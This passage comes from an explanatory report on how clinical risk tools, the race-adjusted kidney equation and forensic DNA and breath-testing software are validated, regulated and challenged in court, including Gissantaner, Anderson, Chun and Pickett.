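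The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new version cannot give reliable scores that early without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of cases there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

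The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### How a sound tool fails after installation

A tool that passes every test can fail later because the hospital around it keeps changing. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston relied on an alert to remind them to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. Miliard reports in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* that the alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* notes that the lead researcher found the fault by luck while demonstrating the software.

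His team then looked for more malfunctions. They found that an alert for lead screening in children had stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake, and that a software upgrade had set off a flood of spurious alerts. Clinicians complain when they get too many alerts, but they have no reason to notice a missing one, because they see the same thing when a patient doesn't need an alert.

In the team's preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds saw them every year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a summary from the federal patient-safety agency AHRQ, lists the causes as software updates, mismatched data fields and codes, rules that staff switched on or off by accident, and faults in connected systems. None of these involves an error in the medical knowledge behind the alert.

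*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all involving how a drug enters the body. Some lists of drug routes included ones that do not carry the drug into the bloodstream, as with a cream or eye drops. An alert that uses such a list can warn about a dose that poses no risk, or count a patient as already receiving a medicine when they are not.

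Hospitals can look for these faults by counting how often alerts fire. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined the firing rates of 226 alert rules over time, using expert inspection of the charts and statistical process control, a factory method that flags counts outside their normal range. If an alert that usually fires 40 times a week stops firing, the change is obvious on a chart even if no doctor has noticed it. A risk score is harder to monitor this way because it may keep appearing every 15 minutes, slightly wrong, after one of its inputs disappears.

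Patients also change, or differ from those whose data the developer used to build the tool. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The Illinois parole tables had the same problem.

Using a tool can also distort later tests of it. Researchers usually identify sepsis from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The patient then counts as a sepsis case that the model predicted. This problem has no standard solution, according to the 2026 study of Epic's second version. The study's main evidence against such distortion in its own results is that sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the switch to that version.

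### Taking race out of the kidney equation

The equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) had a different problem, even though it worked as its designers intended. Doctors use it to judge how well the kidneys filter blood, based on the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Researchers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function, so they added a term for race. The 2009 version multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for patients whom the laboratory recorded as Black. If a white patient's estimate was 20, a Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex had an estimate of 23.

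Those three points could delay a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their kidney function falls to about 20. A Black patient at 23 had to get sicker before that time began to count. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes years of delay in reaching life-saving transplants.

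The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, and in 2021 it recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, which researchers had refitted without race. The change reduces accuracy. If Black patients do have higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function, a single equation will slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. The task force in effect preferred these errors to a rule that treated a social category as a biological measurement.

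In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets transplant policy in the United States, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations. This did not help people already on the list, so a second policy gave transplant programs 365 days to review their lists and request corrections. Every program had to attest by January 3, 2024 that it had finished (OPTN, 2024). Under OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, a program requesting a correction needed documents showing that the patient's estimate had been above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it.

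American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* reports a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that counted more than 21,000 corrected waiting times, with an average gain of just over a year and a half. The study linked the correction policy to about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. UNOS, the nonprofit that has long run the transplant network, counted 506 transplants among patients with corrected times in the first half of 2023, though some would have received a kidney anyway.

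A new equation takes effect at once, but patients can recover waiting time lost to the old one only if someone kept their records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 received none because the hospital could not find the laboratory results that the policy required, and nine had died.

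The equation has yet to be adopted for other decisions that depend on kidney function. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for prescribers to use race-free estimates in medication decisions. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have also dropped race from other tools.

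### Rules on disclosure and discrimination

Two federal rules from 2024 bear on these failures, and they place duties on different people. The first, HTI-1, binds software developers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record systems, published it in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) says the rule's aim is to let users judge whether a decision support tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Since January 1, 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified system has had to give users detailed information about it, such as its intended use, training data and test results. ONC calls this an AI "model card".

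The rule sets no minimum for accuracy, so a developer with an optimistic internal test could disclose it and comply. Epic's customers already had access to the company's accuracy figures before the Michigan study. Disclosure helps most when a hospital has people who can compare the developer's patients with the hospital's own or run a local test.

ONC, now called ASTP/ONC, has since proposed to withdraw the requirement through a rule called HTI-5. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), HTI-5 would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency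 cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The requirement had applied for only about a year, leaving little time for evidence of usefulness to appear. The agency still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026, and the 2024 duties continue until a final rule takes effect.

The anti-discrimination rule applies to the users of tools. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. It covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals, doctors and insurers within its scope have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination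 from each one. The rule does not ban the use of race as an input. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set the rule aside insofar as it extended to gender identity, but the decision did not remove the duty to identify tools that use race.

A hospital can meet that duty only if it knows what goes into its software. This was easy to find out for the kidney equation, because researchers had published the formula and laboratories often printed separate results for Black patients. For a commercial model with hundreds of inputs, the hospital depends on the developer to list them, and HTI-5 would end the federal requirement that developers do so.

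## Deciding whether an algorithm's output is admissible evidence

A crime laboratory can adopt DNA software without the kind of approval IDx-DR needed from the FDA. The laboratory does its own testing of the program, and if a defendant objects to the result, a judge decides whether a jury may hear it. American judges have usually allowed these results. They disagree most about samples near the limit of what laboratories have tested, such as traces of a few cells.

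### From a DNA mixture to a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists compare DNA at about 20 fixed places in the genome, called loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is an allele, which analysts label by its number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each locus, and the two may be the same.

The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci, sorts the copies by length and charts them as peaks. More DNA gives a taller peak. One person's DNA produces one or two peaks at a locus, so three or more usually mean a mixture. Small samples make the chart harder to read. Copying creates false peaks next to real ones, a real allele may leave no peak, and stray DNA may add an extra one.

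Probabilistic genotyping software starts from this chart. John Buckleton, who co-developed the program STRmix, explained its method to judges in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019) and the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). It works in five steps:

1. The analyst enters the peaks and estimates how many people contributed. The laboratory has already set other values, such as the height below which it treats a peak as noise.
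2. The program proposes a pair of alleles for each contributor at each locus, and an amount of DNA for each person. It calculates how well that proposal explains the real peaks.
3. It changes the proposal slightly and checks the fit again, over and over. Buckleton compared this to the children's game of hot and cold. The program ignores the first 100,000 accepted steps, so that its random starting point does not affect the result.
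4. It counts how often it accepted each combination of alleles and converts the counts into weights that add up to one at each locus.
5. Only then does it compare the suspect's DNA. It divides the probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed by their probability if an unrelated person did, using allele frequencies from population databases.

A simplified example with one locus shows the arithmetic. Suppose the program gives a weight of 0.8 to the possibility that a contributor has alleles 12 and 14, and 0.2 to the possibility that he has two copies of 12. In the population, 10% of alleles at this locus are 12 and 20% are 14. So 4% of people have the pair 12 and 14 (2 × 0.1 × 0.2), and 1% have two copies of 12 (0.1 × 0.1). If the suspect has 12 and 14, the likelihood ratio is:

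0.8 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 23.5

The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so six loci like this one give about 170 million. If the peaks held no information about a contributor, every pair of alleles would get the same weight and the ratio would be 1. Tiny traces therefore tend to produce smaller ratios.

In the same example, 4% of people would get a ratio of 23.5, 1% would get 5.9 and the other 95% would get zero, which averages to 1. The average over strangers is always 1, so no more than about one stranger in 1,000 can reach a ratio of 1,000 by chance. Michael Coble, a forensic geneticist who gave evidence in both cases, credited this rule to the mathematician Alan Turing. The rule does not cover a contributor's brother, who shares many of the contributor's alleles, or a mislabeled tube.

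### What the ratio leaves out

A court has to combine the likelihood ratio with the prior odds that the suspect left the DNA. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 gives a probability of only about 9%, while a ratio of 49 million gives 99.98%.

Laboratories often translate the likelihood ratio into words for the jury, which can hide this difference. The Michigan State Police laboratory describes every ratio of 10,000 or more as "very strong support" for the claim that the person contributed DNA to the sample. But if the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, a ratio of exactly 10,000 leaves an even chance that the DNA came from somebody else.

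In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommended using likelihood ratios in court only where a probability model is warranted, as with high-quality DNA from one person. Courts have not followed this recommendation. The Superior Court of New Jersey called the ratios an established and reliable way to report a comparison and did not reopen the question.

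### Gissantaner: 49 million from eight or nine cells

In September 2015 a neighbor told Michigan police that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. Officers found a pistol in a locked chest in his house. The chest belonged to another resident, also a convicted felon, who had the only key. Prosecutors charged Gissantaner with possessing the gun, a charge that carried a sentence of at least 15 years. Their case rested almost entirely on DNA from the gun's surface.

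The state police laboratory concluded that three people had left DNA on the gun, in shares of 68%, 25% and 7%. The smallest share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated that the mixture was at least 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner and two strangers had contributed than if three strangers had. The laboratory had been using STRmix in casework for less than four months.

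In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence for such programs. It judged STRmix and TrueAllele reliable for mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the total amount of DNA exceeded the method's minimum. Gissantaner's supposed share was about a third of that 20%. The council set these limits because the published evidence went no further, and it did not claim that the programs fail below 20%.

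Judge Janet Neff appointed two experts. Coble recommended admitting the result. Dan Krane, a biologist, answered that the laboratory had not shown where its own use of STRmix stopped being trustworthy. The government then produced a list of further tests on very small contributors. The list left out the tests' likelihood ratios and false positive rate, which Krane said analysts needed in order to know when to distrust a result. In October 2019 the district court excluded the evidence. Neff wrote that her concern was a mixture at the outer limits of the method, where the laboratory had done little testing, and that her decision was not an indictment of the software.

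The federal appeals court that covers Michigan reversed her in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). It held that she had misread several of the Daubert factors:

- **Testing.** A method passes if tests could show it to be wrong. Weaknesses in the tests are generally a matter for cross-examination.
- **Peer review.** More than 50 published articles had addressed STRmix, and outsiders had written at least two of the studies. The law does not require independent authors.
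- **Error rate.** In a study of 300,000 people who were known not to be in a mixture, STRmix wrongly linked about 1% to it, mostly with low ratios.
- **General acceptance.** More than 45 laboratories used the program, including the FBI's.

The appeals court also found that the laboratory had applied the method reliably. The laboratory's tests included a mixture in which one contributor supplied 3.2% of the DNA (32 picograms) and a sample from an old case in which one contributor supplied 4% (10 picograms). The FBI had also tested contributors smaller than Gissantaner's. If the laboratory had no false-positive rates for such samples, the defense could raise that at trial.

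This answers only part of Neff's objection. The tests existed, but a judge cannot tell from a list of tests without results how often the program was wrong at that level. The court added that it was puzzling to trust STRmix's estimate of a 7% share and then doubt its result for a 7% contributor. But estimating how much DNA each person left is generally easier than working out which alleles belong to the person who left the least.

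The ruling left Gissantaner with a good argument for trial. The court noted that a few of his cells could have reached the gun through a handshake with the other resident, or through objects that both men had touched. The likelihood ratio concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there.

### Anderson: "reliable enough"

The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, took the same approach in *United States v. Anderson*, decided on March 26, 2026. State police had found a gun in a bag that also held two loaded magazines and the ID of Hunter Anderson, a parolee who was in the room. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was in the mixture on the gun, so police sent the lab's data to Cybergenetics. The company's TrueAllele program calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed than if another white person had.

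At a two-day hearing, the government identified 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of them. His evidence on errors included a 2014 study he conducted with Virginia's state laboratory, which found a false-positive rate of 0.005%. He estimated the error rate for human analysts at between 2% and 6%.

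The court held that TrueAllele's method had adequate scientific foundations and was "reliable enough" for federal trials. A judge can admit expert testimony without finding it correct, and the court left alleged flaws to cross-examination. It refused Anderson's demand for the program's source code. It also rejected his argument that computer scientists should count among the experts whose acceptance of the method matters, and considered only specialists in forensic DNA.

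The false-positive rate deserves more caution than the court gave it. Rates in other studies of similar software vary widely. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, the FBI found that STRmix wrongly linked 0.1% of non-contributors to a mixture. A 2021 study by Riman and colleagues found rates of 1.35% overall and 2.76% for mixtures of four people. The studies used different mixtures, and harder samples produce more errors, so none of these figures is a program's general error rate.

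The expert estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for Anderson's own result, which is too low for anyone to have observed. Buckleton has testified that STRmix, a different program, has been tested on nine billion comparisons with false donors, about 16,000 times fewer than the 146 trillion in which one error would be expected. An estimate like this covers only chance matches between strangers, not the much larger chance that someone contaminated or mislabeled a sample.

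Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal, and received 78 months in prison. Because of the plea, the cross-examination that the court relied on to expose any flaws never took place before a jury.

### The argument over developers' studies

Honest developers can still produce misleading studies, because they choose which mixtures to test, which conditions to leave out and what counts as an error. Peer reviewers usually judge the manuscript without rerunning the program, so they cannot find failures in samples that nobody tested. In the sepsis case, Epic's and Michigan's figures differed mainly because the two teams measured different things.

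PCAST asked for studies by several groups unconnected to the developers. Scholars who supported Gissantaner on appeal made a related point in a brief that Duke Law summarizes. They described peer review as a stand-in for real scrutiny and said the articles on STRmix did little to show that Michigan's use of it on this sample was reliable.

Some of the evidence that courts treat as independent involves the developers. Buckleton and two other STRmix developers co-wrote the FBI's validation study. In the New Jersey hearing, the technical leader of a county laboratory described how her laboratory had validated the program. It prepared the mixtures and sent the data to the New Zealand institute that makes STRmix, which ran all of the analysis.

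In reply, the Sixth Circuit pointed out that private companies have produced many medical breakthroughs, and that Buckleton is a civil servant whose program earns money for a government agency. Coble gave practical reasons for the shortage of outside studies. Journals want new findings, which a second laboratory's validation rarely provides. Crime laboratories are busy with cases, and outside researchers must buy the software and learn to use it.

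The Superior Court of New Jersey added that laboratory analysts have no personal stake in a program their employer has bought. Each new validation also uses DNA from different people, so it is a fresh test. The court cited a 2024 study in which researchers other than the developers ran one laboratory's DNA mixtures through STRmix with another's settings and found that the settings made little difference. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a neutral expert appointed by a Minnesota federal court reviewed the main studies and found that STRmix had extremely low error rates, at least when used as it was in the studies.

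These replies are convincing on whether the method works at all, since it is hard to believe that so many laboratories would get sensible results from a bad program. They are less convincing about unusual samples, because having many studies does not help if few of them included a mixture like the one in court.

### Courts that refused or reopened the question

New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) had a weaker record than STRmix, since only the laboratory that created it ever used it. In *People v. Collins* (2015), a New York trial judge refused to admit its results. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court criticized lower courts for relying on an insular agency's validation, according to Midpage's summary of *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*. That same year, the federal appeals court for New York held that scientists generally accepted FST. The two courts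 differed on how much one agency's testing could prove.

Judges have also objected to particular uses of STRmix. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), a federal court in California held that it should not be used on a complex mixture that probably came from six people. The same year, in *United States v. Russell*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that a trial judge had made a harmful error by admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing. The appeals court relied heavily on a draft of the NIST review by Butler and colleagues, which found too little public data for outsiders to assess such software.

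The Third Circuit did not find *Russell* persuasive. The final version of the NIST review had dropped its concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA, but kept its concern about public data. The court's only answer to the latter was that the law does not require outside review.

PCAST also warned that different programs can give different results for the same mixture. In Anderson's case, Cybergenetics ran the data through five other programs and got ratios similar to its own. Comparing programs is a useful check because those with different designs are less likely to share a mistake. The check would be stronger if someone other than the developer ran it.

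A long record in court does not settle whether a method is reliable, as the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. French G. Lee* (June 29, 2026) shows. The only evidence linking Lee to two burglaries of a restaurant was five fingerprints. An algorithm searched a fingerprint database and identified him as the suspected source, and a human examiner then compared the prints and agreed. The defense cited error rates of one in 306 and one in 18 from two studies that PCAST had reviewed. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing, partly because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for more than a century.

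The State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) argued that a costly hearing would only re-establish what courts already knew. The supreme court unanimously disagreed and ordered a hearing, noting that neither side had cited a published New Jersey decision that examined the question in depth. It took no view on whether the evidence was reliable, and Lee's conviction stands for now. The court appointed a retired judge, until March 2027 or until it orders otherwise, to report on whether the evidence meets the state's current standard, which resembles Daubert, and what limits should apply if it does.

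Pease, Strauss and Goff (2026), in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, expect the New Jersey fingerprint decision to encourage challenges to other forensic methods. Their law firm represented the Innocence Project, which supported a hearing. The reasoning could apply to DNA software too, since courts often cite earlier rulings as evidence of acceptance, and the weight of those rulings depends on the hearings behind them. The Third Circuit relied partly on the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Gissantaner*, which had cited about ten earlier rulings on STRmix.

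### Do the test samples resemble the evidence?

New Jersey's *Caneiro* decision compares test samples with case samples more closely than either federal appeals ruling. Prosecutors had charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of his family in 2018. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, and the state police laboratory both used STRmix on the evidence. After 12 days of testimony and argument, Judge Marc Lemieux admitted the results.

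The judge reviewed what each laboratory had tested. Bode had used mixtures of two to four people, with contributors as small as 25 picograms and about 5% of the DNA. He noted that none of Bode's case samples fell below both limits. Some may still have fallen below one of them. The state police had tested contributors down to 6.25 picograms and 2%.

Family members complicated the analysis because they share alleles. If two parents and their child contribute equal amounts of DNA, the mixture can appear to come from only two people. The state police had included relatives in their test mixtures, but Bode had not studied them directly. Lemieux concluded that the difficulty was manageable in this case, partly because one victim had a rare mutation that set her DNA apart from her family's.

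Testing the software does not test every decision that the analyst makes. Bode's analyst had examined one sample by eye and reported that a family member was excluded. During the hearing, a defense lawyer reran the sample with that person entered as a possible contributor, and STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favor of inclusion, which was below the level that Bode reports. The analyst explained that Bode had since stopped excluding people on the kind of evidence she had used. The judge found her willingness to recheck her work reassuring.

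The table compares the evidence in the three cases with the testing that the courts described.

| | People in the mixture | Smallest contributor at issue | Range of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gissantaner*, Michigan State Police | 3, possibly 4 | 7%, 49 picograms | Down to 3.2% with 32 picograms; error rates missing |
| *Caneiro*, Bode | Up to 4 | Never below both 5% and 25 picograms | 2 to 4 people, down to about 5% and 25 picograms |
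| *Anderson*, Cybergenetics | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 10 people |

A judge deciding whether a DNA result is reliable should ask whether the validation samples came from the same laboratory and had as many contributors and as little DNA as the sample in the case.

The analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a DNA mixture, and a wrong estimate can change the result. In the FBI's study, the share of non-contributors whom STRmix wrongly linked to a mixture rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when analysts assumed one person too many. In *Gissantaner*, the analyst assumed three contributors but accepted that there might have been four. A judge can ask what the likelihood ratio would be if the analyst had assumed four.

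A judge should ask about both the contributor's share and the absolute amount of DNA. The judge should then ask for test results showing how often the program linked known non-contributors to mixtures of that size, and how high their likelihood ratios were.

A laboratory's test kit, instruments and settings all affect the peaks in the DNA data. Anderson argued that nobody had shown the state laboratory's work was suitable for TrueAllele. The Third Circuit called this speculation because the laboratory had prepared the data but had not run the software. But the software's answer depends on those data, so the tests should cover the laboratory and the program together.

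If the answer to any of these questions is no, the judge can exclude that one result and still allow the program in other cases, as the California court did with the mixture from six people. Under Rule 702, the party offering the evidence has to prove it is reliable, so missing test results should count against that party. In *Gissantaner*, however, the Sixth Circuit left the missing results for the defense to raise before the jury.

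## Letting the affected person inspect the tool

A judge who admits a program's result usually expects the defense to expose its weaknesses through cross-examination. Defense lawyers can do that only if they have information about how the program works, but the makers of these tools often claim that their software is a trade secret. The owner of the COMPAS risk score and the makers of breath-testing machines and DNA programs have all made this claim.

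Courts have chosen among four degrees of access. A defendant who sees only the result can argue about how much it matters. One who also sees the inputs can look for a wrong measurement and, if the method is public, redo the calculation. An expert who can run the software can change the inputs or try samples with known answers. The fullest access includes the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Courts that grant this access do so under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and sets penalties for leaking it.

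### The code inside a breath-testing machine

New Jersey police tested drivers' breath with a machine called the Alcotest 7110. Twenty drivers challenged it, and the state's supreme court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to release its code. King therefore relied on "black box" tests, in which the machine measures samples of known alcohol concentration and nobody examines how it calculates the result. In February 2007 he found the machine reliable, subject to some changes.

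Hoens (2008), writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, saw considerable logic in the view that if a machine is consistently right about known samples, how it works may matter little. But the case involved constitutional rights, so once Draeger had joined the litigation, the court let the defendants have the code analyzed. In a 2007 order, it required them to pay for the analysis.

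The review found one fault that could change a result. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. Two breaths give four readings. If these differ by too much, the driver gives a third breath, which makes six readings, but the programmer had set aside space for only four. The program then altered the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

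Suppose a driver's first breath gives readings of 0.095 and 0.096. The second gives 0.081 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third gives 0.082 and 0.083. The first breath is too far from the others to count. The correct result is 0.079, which the machine truncates to 0.07, just below New Jersey's limit of 0.08. Because of the fault, the machine would instead report 0.08. The court thought as many as 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third breath.

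Draeger's own expert identified this error, and the company's programmer admitted it. The code also contained a routine that slightly raised the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's aging, and neither independent reviewer noticed it until the programmer disclosed it. The defendants feared that the routine pushed every fuel-cell reading up to match the infrared one. In response, the court cited black-box evidence that the machine had measured known solutions accurately and that the fuel-cell reading was often the higher of the two.

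The court held that the Alcotest was reliable, subject to conditions. It ordered the State to correct the storage error, restore a feature that shut the machine down after a serious fault, and print the software version on every report. Until the State made these changes, prosecutors had to recalculate the result on a worksheet whenever a driver had given three breaths. The corrected software would have made the State's database of test results unusable, so in September 2013 the New Jersey Supreme Court released the State from making the software changes, and the worksheet stayed in use.

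The worksheet worked only because each printed report listed all of the driver's readings. If the machine had printed just the final figure, knowing about the error would not have helped anyone it had already affected.

### Showing a need for code that nobody has seen

Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, has fought hardest to keep its code private. Martell Chubbs asked for the code after California prosecutors charged him with a 1977 murder. One laboratory had estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans had the matching DNA profile. TrueAllele then calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The trial judge ordered the company to produce the code, and when prosecutors refused to hand it over, he excluded the TrueAllele result.

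The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015) overturned the order. The court required a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to the defense. Chubbs's expert had declared that only the code would allow a full check of the analysis, but he had not explained how he would use it or what it might reveal. The defense already had the company's articles, manuals and patent documents. Cybergenetics had also offered to run a limited set of tests on data from the defense, but it would not supply a working copy of the $60,000 program.

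Another California appeals court went further in 2018, directing a trial judge to refuse a request for the STRmix program itself, as well as its code and the developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*.

Under this rule, a defendant like Chubbs must say what is probably wrong with a program before anyone on his side has looked inside it. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division also required the defense to show a particularized need, and found that it had. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. His expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. Adams described what he would examine, which engineering standards he would apply and how a defect could alter a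 likelihood ratio.

The court told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis (including how far expert testimony supports it), how specific it is, what safeguards are available for the company's property, and any other facts particular to the case. Pickett was entitled to the code and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. The judges relied on *Chun*, which bound them, and on a distinction that PCAST, the presidential science council, drew in 2016 between whether a method is scientifically valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. Nobody independent had established whether TrueAllele's software carried out its method correctly.

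The company had offered to let Pickett's expert read the code, but only under strict limits. He would have to read it on the company's computer, under supervision and on video, and take notes only by hand. A breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. That estimate supports letting a reviewer search the code and run parts of it, which the company's terms did not allow. The defense proposed an order that would let the expert copy short extracts but would keep everything under seal and exclude anyone with an interest in a competing product. At oral argument, the state attorney general's lawyers conceded that disclosure would not harm the State's case.

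Many of the rulings Cybergenetics could cite in its favor rest on one Pennsylvania decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). That court said scientists could validate a program without its code, and that the company could not sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. According to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges described the later rulings as a "house of cards" because those courts had relied on *Foley* without examining it. The criticism is fair on the commercial point, because letting one expert read the code under threat of criminal contempt does not make the program free to anyone.

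### Whether a program is a witness

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. John Wakefield, whom a New York jury convicted of strangling a man with an amplifier cord, argued that the real witness was the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele. The state laboratory had found the DNA mixture on the cord too complex to compare with his DNA. TrueAllele calculated that the mixture was 5.88 billion times more probable if he had contributed to it than if an unrelated Black person had. For DNA on a shirt collar, the laboratory's figure was 1 in 1,088, and TrueAllele's was 170 quintillion.

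In *People v Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore agreed with the defendant that the TrueAllele report was "testimonial", meaning that it was made to help prosecute someone, so he had a right to confront whoever made it. But she held that source code cannot be that person because nobody can cross-examine it. An analyst chooses the program's settings and decides how many times to run it, and Perlin, its developer, had testified and answered questions.

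The New Jersey court had reached a different result for breath tests in *Chun*, holding that the Alcotest's printout was not testimonial. It instead protected drivers by requiring prosecutors to produce the operator for cross-examination and hand over twelve documents about the machine's upkeep and the operator's training.

A program cannot take the stand, but a lawyer may still need its code to question its author. Wakefield's lawyer told the trial judge that his experts would read the code and that he would then question Perlin, its author. New York's highest court held that he had not properly preserved this argument, and added that he had never filed a motion showing a particular need. His request had also failed under the discovery statute of the time, because a private company owned the code and prosecutors did not have it.

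Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she thought the trial judge was wrong to admit the results without independent access to the code. Perlin had taken part in every validation study that prosecutors put into evidence at the hearing, though the majority pointed out that laboratories had independently carried out four others. In a summary of her opinion, New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that the state's highest court has not yet decided whether a defendant may see proprietary code under a protective order.

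### Running the program without reading it

Hunter Anderson, in the Third Circuit case, had more access to TrueAllele than Chubbs or Wakefield did. His lawyers could use a computer running the program, with the DNA data from his case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. They also had the program's algorithm and a log of changes to its code, including bug fixes.

Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, held that the defense's ability to test the method was enough, because the question under Daubert was whether the method could be tested. He described source code as "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements the algorithm. He added that a Daubert hearing is not a tool for discovery, and that other rules already require prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defendant. Those rules generally cover only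 evidence the prosecution team possesses, so they are of little use when a private company holds the code.

A defense expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, TrueAllele would contain about 1,000 errors. The court called this speculation because nobody had tied the average to TrueAllele or to Anderson's result. *Chun* gives that view some support, since the defendants' expert there claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but only one could produce a wrong report.

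In an earlier federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, a judge had let defense experts read TrueAllele's code under a protective order. Anderson hired one of those experts, and it weighed heavily against Anderson that the expert identified no specific fault at the hearing to support the argument about average error rates. The expert had wanted fuller access than he received in *Ellis*, and the order in that case restricted what he could reveal. But the court noted that Anderson never asked for permission to use what the expert had learned. If a protective order prevents one defendant's findings from being shared with the next, each defendant has to start the review again.

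The table shows what the defense received, or what the court said it should receive, in each case.

| Case | Tool | Access apart from the code | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chun* (2008) | Alcotest | All breath readings and upkeep records | Reviewed by independent experts |
| *Chubbs* (2015) | TrueAllele | Manuals, articles and data; limited tests by the company | Refused |
| *Dominguez* (2018) | STRmix | Program and internal validation studies refused | Refused |
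| *Pickett* (2021) | TrueAllele | Design, testing and bug records | Granted under a protective order |
| *Wakefield* (2022) | TrueAllele | About 1,500 pages of documents | Refused |
| *Anderson* (2026) | TrueAllele | Running program, algorithm and change log | Refused |

### What the release of FST's code revealed

The strongest evidence for the value of reading a tool's code comes from New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The city resisted a subpoena for the code, but a federal judge made the city release it under a protective order and later unsealed it.

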